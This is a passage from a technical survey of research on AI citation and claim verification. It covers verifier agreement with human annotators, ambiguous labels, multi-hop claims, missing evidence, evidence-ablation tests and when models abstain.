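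In 85% of the disagreements, or roughly 21 of the 80 claims, the model accepted a claim that the researcher considered not fully supported. This is the more serious kind of error for oversight, because a person may never see a claim that the model accepts. Claims written by Elicit's product caused many of the disagreements, and the researchers often found them confusing. When those claims were excluded, agreement rose to 75% on claims and 81% on citations. With only 80 claims, the overall figure of 69% agreement on claims could easily be off by ten points in either direction.

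Other studies report much closer agreement. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, checked claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made with citations to YouTube videos. The verifiers read each video's transcript, title and description. Two people labelled about 100 claims each, half of which Gemini 3 Flash had judged unsupported:

| Agreement with | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
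|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 90.2% | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| Annotator 2 | 95.0% | 94.1% | 90.1% |

Annotator 2 considered 46 of the claims unsupported. Gemini 3 Flash caught all of them and GPT-5.2 all but one, while Grok 4.1 Fast accepted seven.

Agreement was also high in *Verified Misguidance*, a study of search-based chatbots by Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026). Their verifier, GPT-4o-mini, performed five classification tasks, including rating how faithfully a sentence reflected its source. Its kappa with the majority vote of three annotators ranged from 0.788 to 0.879 across the tasks. The citations may have been unusually easy to judge, because most were either fully supported or entirely made up.

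*LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's verdicts on citations of Chinese law with a legal expert's. Both judged whether a report described a statute or court case faithfully and whether that source supported the claim. The model agreed with the expert in 86% to 96% of cases, depending on the question and the type of source. Kappa averaged 0.82 across these two questions and a third, whether the source existed.

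The expert had also led the refining of the labelling rules, during which the team adjusted the model's instructions. A second expert, who had been less involved, chose the same label as the first for 79.6% of the descriptions of statutes, while the model did so for 87.6%. This suggests that the model had learned one expert's way of applying the rules, which is useful if others accept those rules but doesn't make its verdicts more correct than the second expert's. Li, Xie and colleagues describe the result as agreement with their protocol, not with objective legal truth.

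In *GANDR* (2026), another legal study, a verifier choosing among four verdicts matched two annotators with legal training in only 45.8% of the cases on which the annotators agreed, with a kappa of 0.275. The annotators agreed with each other in 88.5% of all cases, so vague rules are unlikely to explain the verifier's low score. The verifier often recognised that a claim lacked sufficient support but chose the wrong verdict to describe the problem. Of the 35 claims it marked as "miscited", the annotators gave 15 that label. Someone who only needs to know which citations to open would be less affected by this confusion than the 45.8% suggests.

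### Label balance and strictness

A verifier's F1 depends on the share of citations in the test that are supported, even if its error rates stay the same. GPT-5.4-mini's F1 for support in Leung and colleagues' test was 0.67. With the same error rates, it would score 0.84 if half the citations were supported and 0.88 if 80% were. The scores of 0.65 to 0.75 in that study are therefore not comparable with the score of 80% in *AttributionBench*, where half the claims were supported. Error rates are easier to compare across tests, though they also depend on how difficult the citations are.

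Verifiers can also disagree because they apply different standards. In the study of video citations, verifiers judged between 3.7% and 18.7% of claims unsupported, depending on how strict they were. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast gave the same verdict on more than 96% of claims. GPT-5.2 rejected more, mainly because it had a lower threshold for calling a claim overstated. Annotator 1 accepted 12 of the claims that GPT-5.2 rejected, which Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello interpret as borderline cases where the human was more lenient. For example, if a claim says that a treatment "prevents" headaches and the cited video says that it "can help", a verifier could reasonably accept or reject the claim.

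How strictly people judge support depends on their instructions, and perhaps on their expertise. Hwang and colleagues also had specialists compare pairs of reports, including on how well the citations supported the claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the specialists on 63.3% of pairs when the questions were close to their field, and on 53.3% when the specialists had written the questions themselves, on topics they knew intimately. The researchers suggest that people with deeper knowledge have more specific expectations of what a source must show. The two groups contained only 60 and 75 pairs, so the difference could also be due to chance.

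Stricter instructions do not necessarily make a model more accurate. Li, Yue and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to check every detail of a claim, and later to draw reasonable inferences as well. Overall scores barely changed, because a rise in wrong rejections mostly offset the drop in wrong acceptances. Examples may work better than instructions. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 general-purpose models, and all but one improved when the prompt included nine worked examples. OpenAI's o1 did best, with a macro-F1 of 88.7%. The researchers suspect examples help because instructions that cover every unusual case are hard to write.

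### Subject matter and near misses

A test is also harder when its unsupported citations closely resemble good ones. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, studied this by altering citations in American court opinions and legal briefs. Some named a different case. Others named the right case but the wrong page, and the models received the text of that page. The study covered 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, one of them at two settings.

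The models caught 93% to 100% of citations to a case from an unrelated document. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions, and 52% to 83% in briefs. When they failed, it was because they accepted a page on the same subject as if it supported the claim. These are some of the results for court opinions:

| Verifier | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations rejected |
|---|---|---|
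| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.5% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% |

GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages, but it also rejected about a third of the valid citations. Telling the models to look for support on the cited page itself helped them catch another 10% to 28% of the wrong pages in court opinions, though they also rejected more valid citations.

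Some of the wrong pages may have supported the claim after all, since a court can discuss the same point over several pages. Verma had three legal analysts judge 23 citations from each collection without seeing the expected answers. The analysts agreed with those answers 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Labeling errors could explain some of the missed pages, but probably not half of them.

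The models in Leung and colleagues' study caught most planted errors, probably because many of the edits made the claim directly contradict its source. For example, a verifier can reject the claim that a sum is finite if the textbook it cites describes the sum as infinite. But if the cited page is about the right court case and never mentions the point in question, nothing on it contradicts the claim, and the verifier has to notice that support is missing. A writer that attaches plausible sources to claims it didn't get from them would tend to produce this second kind of error.

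### Ambiguous and mistaken labels

When a model's verdict differs from the gold label, the label is sometimes wrong or the example ambiguous. Seo, Han and colleagues had four models judge 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Other models then reviewed the reasoning behind each verdict that differed from the gold label, and flagged 344 examples in which the reasoning looked sound. The researchers examined these by hand and concluded that the gold label was wrong in 117, the example was ambiguous in 159, and the verifier was wrong in 68. Of all 1,749 examples, then, at least 6.7% were mislabelled and 9.1% were ambiguous.

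They sorted the ambiguous examples by their main cause:

- *Context (37.7%).* The source is incomplete or refers to something indirectly. For instance, the claim gives a person's full name and the source gives only part of it.
- *Language (29.6%).* A word or sentence has more than one reasonable meaning.
- *Knowledge (20.1%).* The reader needs a fact that the source leaves out. One claim was about the "Red Devils", and the article said "United". A football fan would know that both are names for Manchester United, but an annotator might not.
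- *Numbers (10.1%).* The verdict depends on how much rounding is acceptable, as when a source gives 1000.3 and the claim says 1000.

The remaining 2.5% fit none of these groups. Two strong models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with each other on 85.3% of the clear examples but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's macro-F1 from 76.0% to 86.0% and o1's from 72.7% to 85.4%. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth among the nine models. It had done best on the ambiguous examples, perhaps because it had learned in training how such benchmarks tend to label them.

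The cleaned scores are probably somewhat too high. The researchers checked a label only when at least one of four models disagreed with it, so they would have missed any wrong label that all four agreed with. They left these models out of the comparison to avoid favouring them, but other language models may make similar mistakes. Still, the study makes it hard to treat the gap between a verifier's score and 100% as its error rate. It also suggests that when two good verifiers differ over a citation, the claim may be ambiguous, and a person could ask the writer to reword it instead of deciding which verifier is right.

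### Newer models

*SciTrue* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, which are newer than any verifier in the studies above, on scientific claims whose evidence included figures. The project's best legitimate system judged 93.5% of pairs of claims correctly. It was helped by being able to use the fact that the claims came in pairs, which a verifier checking a real report could not do.

The researchers also found a mistake in their own evaluation. An early score of 99.4% came from software that used a hidden field linking the paired claims and filled in a default answer whenever a call to a model failed. They warn that other results that nobody has cross-checked could contain similar errors.

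The new models' clearest advantage was in reading figures. *SciTrue* attributes an accuracy gap of 1.8 points to this skill for Claude Fable 5 and 2.5 for GPT-5.5, compared with 14.4 for Qwen3-VL-30B, a smaller open model. Error rates from older verifiers may therefore overstate how often new models misjudge claims that rely on charts. For written sources, Verma's results are a reason to test each new model before assuming it is better. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught fewer wrong pages than GPT-5 did in both opinions and briefs.

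## Claims that need several passages

So far, one source has usually been enough to settle a claim, but multi-hop claims need several passages. One example is "The founder of Acme was born in France", which comes from Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, a study that separates failures to find evidence from failures to judge it. Establishing this claim takes three passages:

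1. Mira founded Acme.
2. Mira was born in Alder.
3. Alder is a city in France.

A reader with all three would accept the claim at once. With any two of them, the question stays open.

Scores on standard tests are weak evidence of how well models check claims that need several passages, because the tests contain few of them. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on nine widely used datasets, then sorted the explanations by type of reasoning. Most involved finding text that matched the claim. Combining several pieces of information was much rarer, although one dataset of news summaries required it about half the time. The researchers kept only the 79% of examples on which the model agreed with the gold label, which may have removed some of the harder ones.

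### Finding all the passages

A search using the claim's own words will probably find the first Acme passage, and may find the second because it also contains the word "born". The third passage shares only the word "France" with the claim, and so do many other pages. Nothing in the claim suggests searching for Alder. That name comes from the second passage, so the checker has to search, read that passage, and then search again to find the third.

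A citation check avoids this problem if the writer cites all three pages, but writers often cite too little. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) studied the notes that AI agents save about past conversations, each with citations to the passages it came from. The cited passages were insufficient for 42.5% of the notes in one collection and 51.0% in another. A wider search of the same conversations found support for about 60% of these insufficiently cited notes. Where the citations were sufficient, 23% of the notes in the first collection and 15% in the second needed several passages together.

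Finding the right passages quickly gets harder as a claim needs more of them. In *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers wrote claims that took two Wikipedia articles to check, then made some harder by replacing a name with a description. In one claim, "Patrick Carpentier" became the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 season of a motor-racing series, so the claim no longer named the driver whose article the checker needed. The researchers then ran a search that ranked articles by the words they shared with the claim. The top 100 results included every necessary article for 80% of the two-article claims, 39% of the three-article claims and 15% of the four-article claims.

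The verifier judged 73.7% of claims correctly using the evidence it had found, and 81.2% when given all the necessary evidence. With no evidence, it still scored 63.7%, compared with about 50% for guessing, so some of its accuracy came from clues in the wording of the claims.

Modern search by meaning does better than word matching, but finding the right page isn't always enough. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) examined the steps that went wrong on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions. In 47% of those steps, the search had returned the expected passage but the system could not extract the necessary fact. Newer tests also use much longer sources. *XL-DocBench* (2026) has 1,519 questions about very long professional documents, and 165 of the questions need evidence from more than one PDF. *BRIDGE* (Xiang, Han and Ding, 2026) used long scientific papers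 with the evidence spread over text, tables and figures. It found systematic weaknesses in how models combined that evidence, which scoring only the final answers would have hidden.

### Two opposite errors

Suppose that a checker has all the sources but shows them to the verifier one at a time. If $V(c, e_k)$ is the verifier's score for claim $c$ with source $e_k$, the checker accepts the claim when the best score reaches a threshold $\tau$:

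$$\max_k V(c, e_k) \geq \tau$$

Liu and Zhao point out that this rule rejects a valid multi-hop claim whenever each source alone scores below the threshold. A better verifier wouldn't help. The low scores are correct, since no single source supports the claim.

An invented report on home insulation shows this error and its opposite:

> In 2025, Westmark's grant scheme insulated 12,000 homes (A), or 6% of the region's housing (A, B). Its loan scheme insulated 8,000 (C), which makes 20,000 homes in all. As a result, household gas use fell by 5% (D).

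Source A is the grant scheme's annual report, and source B is a census that counted 200,000 homes in Westmark. Dividing the report's figure by the census figure gives 6%, but neither source contains that percentage. A verifier that reads only one of them should answer "not enough evidence", so the check flags a claim that the two sources together support.

The rest of the paragraph has the opposite problem. Source C confirms the 8,000 homes, and source D confirms the 5% fall in gas use. If the program splits the text into those separate findings, every part passes. But the sources don't establish the joins between them:

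| Join | What the sources leave open |
|---|---|
| Total: the schemes insulated 20,000 homes | Some homes may have used both schemes, so the total could be as low as 12,000 |
| Cause: insulation reduced gas use | The winter may have been mild, or gas prices may have risen |
| Comparison: if the report added that loans cost less per home | One scheme's costs may include administration and the other's may not |

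A verifier may avoid both errors if it is given all the sources together and a claim that keeps the links between its parts. It must still detect any link that the sources don't support.

### Whether verifiers notice a bad join

*When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with claims about clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. GPT-5-mini took a true claim and mapped out the facts behind it and the conclusions that follow from combining them. It then corrupted one conclusion, for example by overgeneralising it, and left the facts intact. People removed any resulting claims that were ambiguous or accidentally true. The ordinary false claims used for comparison had a more obvious fault, such as a changed number.

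All eight commercial models rejected fewer of the claims with a false join, by between 2 and 27 percentage points. These are six of the results for clinical trials:

| Verifier | Ordinary false claims rejected | False joins rejected | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1% | 88.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6% | 86.2% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.1% | 84.7% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 82.3% | 84.2% |
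| o4-mini | 91.1% | 76.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6% | 73.9% | 86.1% |

The models that caught the most false joins also tended to reject more true claims. Stricter instructions had the same effect on Gemini 3.0 Flash, even when they told it to list and check every part. Giving models the relevant facts separately didn't consistently help, but explaining how the facts combine did. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models can find the facts but have trouble combining them. They tested joins within a single source, such as between two sentences in one trial report, so the results don't cover the added difficulty of working across documents.

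Liu and Zhao studied agent notes that combine separate passages. In one real case, a user hoped to found a sports academy, according to one passage, and had a supportive social network, according to another. The agent's note combined these into a claim that she was building the academy with that network's support. Liu and Zhao tested several methods of catching such errors on a controlled set of notes. Qwen3 30B caught 60.8% of the unsupported combinations when it judged each note as a whole, but only 16.5% when it judged atomic claims separately. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 93.7% and zero. Another method, based on questions about the role each person or thing plays in a statement, raised Gemma's figure to 97.5%, but Gemma then kept only 20.5% of the valid notes that needed several passages.

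A false claim can be more convincing when its parts are true. When Liu and Zhao replaced the plausible passages behind invalid notes with irrelevant ones, models accepted at most 10% of those notes, down from between 65% and 88%. This is a problem for citation checking because a careless synthesis in a research report usually has relevant sources for each part.

### Gaps that models fill from memory

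Missing passages would do less harm if verifiers reliably noticed the gap. Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *INTEGROUND*, tested this on 1,625 claims that each need several pieces of evidence. They took 340 from a collection of science facts, 285 from Wikipedia sentences with web sources, and 500 each from two sets of multi-hop questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which a model rewrote as statements. The average claim needed between 2.8 and 4.5 pieces of evidence, depending on the collection. The researchers built four kinds of evidence set:

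- *Complete:* exactly the necessary pieces.
- *Redundant:* the necessary pieces and some irrelevant ones, chosen at random.
- *Incomplete:* some of the necessary pieces, with at least one missing.
- *Uninformative:* a random draw that lacked at least one necessary piece and included at least one irrelevant one.

The right verdict is "supported" for the first two and "not supported" for the others. The study compared six language models with two *entailment classifiers*, which are smaller models trained specifically to decide whether one text follows from another. Averaging the published scores over the four collections gives these shares of correct verdicts:

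| Verifier | Complete | Redundant | Incomplete | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier, larger | 62% | 55% | 93% | 97% |
| Entailment classifier, smaller | 68% | 67% | 90% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 74% | 47% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 79% | 57% | 78% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% | 72% | 60% | 76% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 79% | 78% | 59% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 54% | 90% | 96% |
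| GPT-4o | 74% | 74% | 70% | 85% |

Adding irrelevant material lowered the language models' scores by three points at most. Missing evidence was a much bigger problem, especially on the science facts, where five of the six language models accepted between 66% and 83% of the incomplete sets of evidence. One claim was that the northern hemisphere has the most sunlight in summer. Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet both judged it supported when given only the fact that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the Earth.

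Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models tend to fill gaps in the evidence from memorised knowledge. Consistent with this, the models accepted incomplete evidence most often for familiar science and least often for MuSiQue's obscure chains of facts, such as which three car makers opened American plants in 1981. But the experiment didn't measure what each model already knew, and some of the gaps were trivial. For example, the sunlight claim officially needs three facts, one of which is that a hemisphere is a kind of place. Evidence without that fact counts as incomplete, though few readers would need to be told it.

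A verifier needs some knowledge of its own. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a specialised verifier that rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C, because the source gave the temperature as 212°F. A verifier may use outside knowledge to convert units, but not to supply the birthplace of Acme's founder. Telling it to ignore all outside knowledge could prevent both.

The classifiers were better at detecting missing evidence, but they rejected about a third of the claims whose evidence was complete. Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved much like them, so model type doesn't fully explain the difference. When the researchers also gave language models a classifier's verdict, the models detected missing evidence more often but wrongly rejected more supported claims. On MuSiQue, no verifier accepted more than 59% of the complete sets of evidence. The language models all date from 2024, and newer ones may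 do better.

The study also compared ways of searching for evidence. Splitting a claim into smaller facts rarely helped, probably because it adds no new information. Splitting the Acme claim, for example, produces neither "Mira" nor "Alder". Having a model write the premises that would make the claim true, then searching for those, was more promising. It found more of the necessary evidence in 10 of 16 combinations of search method and collection, but less in all four combinations that used the Wikipedia claims. Letting a model read the first results, work out what was missing and write a new query improved the search more consistently.

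### Checking each step before the next

Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, check the reasoning itself in stages. Their method shares only its name with Google DeepMind's 2024 fact-checker. It answers multi-hop questions from a supplied set of passages:

1. The writer proposes one step, consisting of two things and the relation between them, such as "Mira, founded, Acme".
2. A separate verifier compares the step with the passages and the earlier steps.
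3. If the step fails, the verifier explains the error and suggests a correction. The writer can retry up to three times.
4. Once a step passes, the writer moves on to the next, up to a limit of ten.

The researchers tested five small and medium-sized writer models on 3,000 questions. Average accuracy rose from 76.7% without a verifier to 85.6% with one. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three question sets, it rose from 63.9% to 75.6%. When the writer checked its own steps instead, the overall average fell to 75.2%, which favours a separate verifier. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, gained about three points each on 300 questions, although GPT-5.4 mini did slightly worse on MuSiQue.

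Another version of the verifier can write a search query for missing evidence, and the writer then receives the results. When the researchers removed one necessary passage, writers answered 44.9% of questions correctly without these results and 85.8% with them.

These experiments measured final answers, so they don't show how often the verifier accepted an unsupported step. The questions were also unusually clean, because the researchers excluded those for which their program had found no complete chain of evidence. These made up between 3% and 14% of the original questions, depending on the dataset.

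A finished report usually gives only the conclusion, so a checker has to guess the steps behind it. A writer could save each step while working, along with the passage that supports it. In the Westmark example, a reviewer reading that record would see that the two figures were added without any step establishing that the schemes had insulated different homes.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose that a verifier judges each of three steps correctly 95% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that all three judgements are right is

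$$0.95^3 \approx 0.857$$

About one claim in seven would then have at least one misjudged step.

Suppose also that a claim passes only if every step passes, and that the verifier misjudges 5% of supported steps and 5% of unsupported ones. It then rejects 14.3% of three-step claims whose steps all have support. If one step is unsupported, the claim passes only if the verifier misses that step and accepts the other two, which happens $0.05 \times 0.95^2 \approx 4.5\%$ of the time. Accumulated errors therefore mostly cause false alarms, provided that the checker treats the joins as steps. If the only fault is in a join that nobody listed as a step, the claim passes 85.7% of the time.

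False alarm rates can vary widely between models. Liu and Zhao took valid notes and asked verifiers to confirm four additional true details. The acceptance rate fell only from 99.4% to 98.1% with Qwen3 30B, but from 97.4% to 35.5% with Llama 3.3 70B and from 93.3% to 2.6% with Gemma 4 31B.

Multiplying the rates is only a rough guide because mistakes are rarely independent. If each step is still judged correctly 95% of the time, the chance of getting all three right could range from 85%, when the mistakes always fall on different claims, to 95%, when they always fall on the same ones. An early mistake can also spoil the later steps. If the first search finds the founder of a different company called Acme, the checker will look up the wrong person's birthplace, and its later judgements may be useless for checking the claim even if they are right about the passages it reads.

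Dependence between checks is more harmful when a later check is meant to catch what an earlier one missed. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong figures in a chain of four models that produced financial reports. The first model extracted figures from company filings, the second did calculations with them, the third wrote the text and the fourth reviewed it. GPT-4o, without access to the filings, detected 72.0% of the errors in the first model's output but 50.9% in the final report.

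In a separate experiment, a program compared the numbers with reference figures at each of the three handovers. It missed 24.6% of the planted errors at the first, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. If the checks had been independent, 10.6% of the errors would have got past all three. In fact 23.1% did, because the second and third checks together caught only about 6% of the errors the first had missed, rather than the expected 57%. Repeating similar checks can therefore give much less protection than one would expect from their separate miss rates.

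## Missing, partial and conflicting evidence

"Not enough evidence" is the hardest verdict for a verifier to get right. One clear passage can be enough to accept or reject a claim, but to conclude that evidence is missing, the verifier has to check everything it received and find nothing that settles the question. It may also accept the claim from memorised knowledge, regardless of what the source contains. A verifier *abstains* when it answers "not enough evidence".

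### Silence and contradiction

A source can fail to support a claim in several ways, which call for different corrections. Take the invented claim "Tarnshire's vaccination programme reached 90% of children in 2023":

| What the cited source contains | Right verdict | What the writer should do |
|---|---|---|
| A figure of 71% for the same children and year | Contradicted | Correct the figure |
| A description of the programme without any figures | Not enough evidence | Find another source or drop the claim |
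| A figure of 90% for children in the county's towns | Not enough evidence, though part of the claim has support | Limit the claim to the towns |
| The health department's figure of 90% and a household survey's figure of 74% | Conflicting evidence | Report both figures |

A contradiction means that either the claim or the source is wrong. If the source is silent, the claim may still be true.

Schemes with only two verdicts, supported and unsupported, hide the difference between claims a source contradicts and claims it doesn't settle. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. A smaller model then compared claims from the articles with Wikipedia. Where Wikipedia covered the subject, it supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle the other 30.5%. With two verdicts, nearly a third of the claims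 would have been "unsupported", and a reader could easily have taken them to be false. The 1.2% may be too high, because a person who reviewed 99 of the model's verdicts, 33 of each kind, counted only 24 contradictions. The articles had no citations, so these figures are not citation error rates.

### Removing the evidence that a verifier cites

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a verifier used the source, because memorised knowledge can produce the same correct verdict. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested this by taking the evidence away:

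1. The verifier reads a claim and a numbered list of sentences, gives a verdict, and cites the sentences behind it.
2. The researchers delete the cited sentences and ask for a new verdict.
3. They repeat this until they have removed evidence four times.

The full text supports or contradicts every claim used in the test. One claim is that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. Once the sentence stating this is removed, the verifier should abstain unless another sentence also supports the claim.

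Let $a_0$ be the verifier's accuracy with the full text, and $a_r$ the share of claims that still receive the original correct verdict after $r$ removals. With $R = 4$, the study's three measures are

$$IS = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0} \qquad ER = 1 - \frac{a_R}{a_0} \qquad IO = 1 - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r$$

*Immediate sensitivity* ($IS$) is the share of the initial accuracy lost after one removal. *End-state retention* ($ER$), despite its name, is the share lost after the last removal. *Ideal offset* ($IO$) is the average share lost over all four rounds. Higher values are better for all three. On FEVER, GPT-4o-mini began with 87.2% accuracy. It still gave the original verdict for about 39% of claims after one removal and 19% after four, which gives an $IS$ of 55% and an $ER$ of 78%. Its $IO$ was 71%.

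This table gives immediate sensitivity and then end-state retention, in per cent, for claims about Wikipedia subjects, science, climate and COVID-19:

| Verifier | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 75, 98 | 76, 98 | 74, 97 | 71, 96 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 67, 95 | 74, 100 | 80, 100 | 69, 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55, 78 | 63, 99 | 75, 97 | 66, 97 |
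| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60, 83 | 62, 97 | 55, 82 | 53, 93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44, 68 | 48, 93 | 37, 73 | 45, 93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to abstain | 99, 100 | 92, 100 | 96, 100 | 93, 100 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the untrained models rely heavily on memorised knowledge. They also found that, on three of the four datasets, removing evidence moved Llama's internal activity towards the pattern that appeared when Llama judged the claim with no text.

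The scores after one removal probably overstate the problem, because documents often repeat information, and a verifier that finds a second supporting sentence is right to keep its verdict. Repetition is a less convincing explanation for the FEVER results after four removals, when Llama still gave the original verdict for about 27% of claims. FEVER's claims come from Wikipedia, which language models have usually seen in training, so Llama may have relied on what it learned there.

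The training remedy, called REAL, presents each claim twice. The first copy comes with the full text $S$, and the model learns to give the correct verdict $l^*$ and cite the evidence $E^*$. The second comes with the evidence removed, and the model learns to answer "not enough information" ($NEI$) and cite nothing. Training minimises

$$-\log P(l^*, E^* \mid c, S) - \log P(NEI, \varnothing \mid c, S \setminus E^*)$$

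where $c$ is the claim. The second copy would teach the wrong lesson if it still contained support that the annotators had overlooked, so the researchers had three other models look for additional evidence to remove.

Training Llama on FEVER alone raised its accuracy there from 83.1% to 95.7%, and its greater sensitivity to missing evidence carried over to the other three datasets. Ordinary training, which used only claims with their evidence, gave slightly higher accuracy on FEVER, at 96.2%, but cut immediate sensitivity to 11%. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing between the two verifiers, because the more accurate one almost never withdrew a verdict.

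REAL was less accurate than ordinary training on Climate-FEVER, at 74.9% compared with 84.5%. The researchers also left out claims that lacked enough evidence from the start, so they did not test REAL on such cases. The models they trained have seven or eight billion parameters, and the two commercial models are cheap ones from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not apply to today's leading models. Anyone with a verifier can run the same test on it by deleting the passage it cites and asking it to check the claim again.

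### Abstaining when the evidence is complete

The language models in Cheng and colleagues' study often accepted claims when the set of evidence was incomplete. Verifiers also abstain when they have all the evidence they need. To see where this happened, Pavlíček and colleagues traced the evidence for 293 claims through a fact-checking program. Of these claims, 100 came from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0, whose claims were written to be difficult for such programs, and 100 from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web.

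The program searched a collection and gave Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, up to eight passages. It then checked the model's verdict against fixed rules and changed any verdict that broke a rule to "not enough information". One rule required every "supported" verdict to come with a passage that the model had marked as supporting the claim.

In the first experiment, the collections contained little besides the evidence that annotators had used, so it was easy to find. A single search found all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The program still labelled 34 claims as lacking evidence when the annotators had judged them supported or contradicted. In 33 of these cases, the model had been given the complete evidence. It abstained in 15 of them, and in the other 18 it reached a verdict that the rules then changed to lacking evidence.

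Many of the model's own abstentions came from applying a stricter standard than the annotators did. One passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film. The annotators thought this contradicted the claim that it was a horror film, but the model did not. A film can be both, so the model's answer is defensible. In four other cases, the evidence showed that a story came from a satirical or fabricated news site, but the model answered that the passages contained nothing about the event itself. Another four cases needed a further step, such as dividing one count by another to check a percentage. Claude proposed these categories and no person independently validated them, so the reasons are less certain than the counts of 15 and 18.

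The errors from the rules would be easier to fix. In five cases, the model concluded in its reasoning that the evidence contradicted the claim, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule detected the mismatch but could only change the verdict to "not enough information". Eight more errors came from a rule meant for claims about what somebody had said. It applied to any claim containing a word from a list of reporting verbs, including one about the share of revenue that "goes to states" in Nigeria. The rules also rejected three correct verdicts because of how the model had assessed the passages. In two of these cases, the claim was supported only by two passages together, and the model had marked each as partial support. In the third, it had recorded no assessments.

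Across all 293 claims, the rules removed ten correct verdicts and turned five wrong ones into correct abstentions. Such rules are still useful because readers cannot check a verdict that comes without a passage. But a program should also save the model's original verdict, so that operators can tell whether the model or a rule caused an abstention. When the original and final verdicts differ, a person could look at the passage.

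When Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical passages, larger models did not abstain less. Abstentions on 215 decidable claims ranged from 17, for the 9B model, to 82. Two larger Qwen models, with 27 and 122 billion parameters, abstained 37 and 28 times. The researchers did not check whether the evidence was complete in this comparison, so some of the abstentions may have been right.

### Why more searching often doesn't help

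For the second experiment, Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small collections with 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and 72,768 archived web documents. The claims and the model stayed the same:

| Claims | Accuracy with the small collection | Accuracy with the full collection |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81.0% | 62.0% |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74.2% | 57.0% |
| AVeriTeC | 65.0% | 36.0% |

On the two Wikipedia datasets, the loss in accuracy with the full collection came almost entirely from claims that should have received "not enough information". The program judged 49 of these 65 claims correctly with the small collections and only 14 with the full one. It judged 101 of the other 128 claims correctly both times. For 39 of the 65, the small collections contained nothing on the subject, which made it easy to abstain. The full collection contained related pages, and the model usually accepted or rejected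 the claim. The researchers did not check whether evidence the annotators had missed justified any of these verdicts.

The same model therefore abstained on some claims with complete evidence and judged others from related pages that did not settle them. Citation checks often involve such pages, because a poor citation usually leads to a page on the right subject. Joren and colleagues (2025) studied both errors in question answering by separating cases with *sufficient context*, where the retrieved text is enough to answer the question, from those without it. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, that study found that small models abstained or made mistakes even when the context was sufficient, while large models tended to answer even when it was insufficient.

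Missing evidence was a bigger problem for AVeriTeC. Only 39 of 99 claims had every page cited by the annotators in the web collections, and the model received all the cited pages for only six. The form of the evidence also changed, from the annotators' short answers to the text of web pages.

Pavlíček and colleagues also tried letting the model search again. One version asked the model whether its evidence was sufficient and, if not, what was missing. This raised scores by one to four points in one run on the full collections but gave no consistent gain in another. A second version let the model choose its own searches. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, this version used almost nine model calls per claim instead of about one, and scored 1.5 points lower than the single search (95% confidence interval −5.2 to +2.1), so the real effect could be a loss or a small gain. It delivered complete evidence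 for 233 claims, compared with 309 for the single search, partly because the model sometimes found the right passages and then left them out of its final selection.

Searching can also lead a model to make mistakes on claims it would otherwise have declined to assess. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025), search results reduced the number of claims GPT-4 declined to assess, but increased both its correct and its wrong verdicts. GPT-4 also tended to guess when the search returned nothing.

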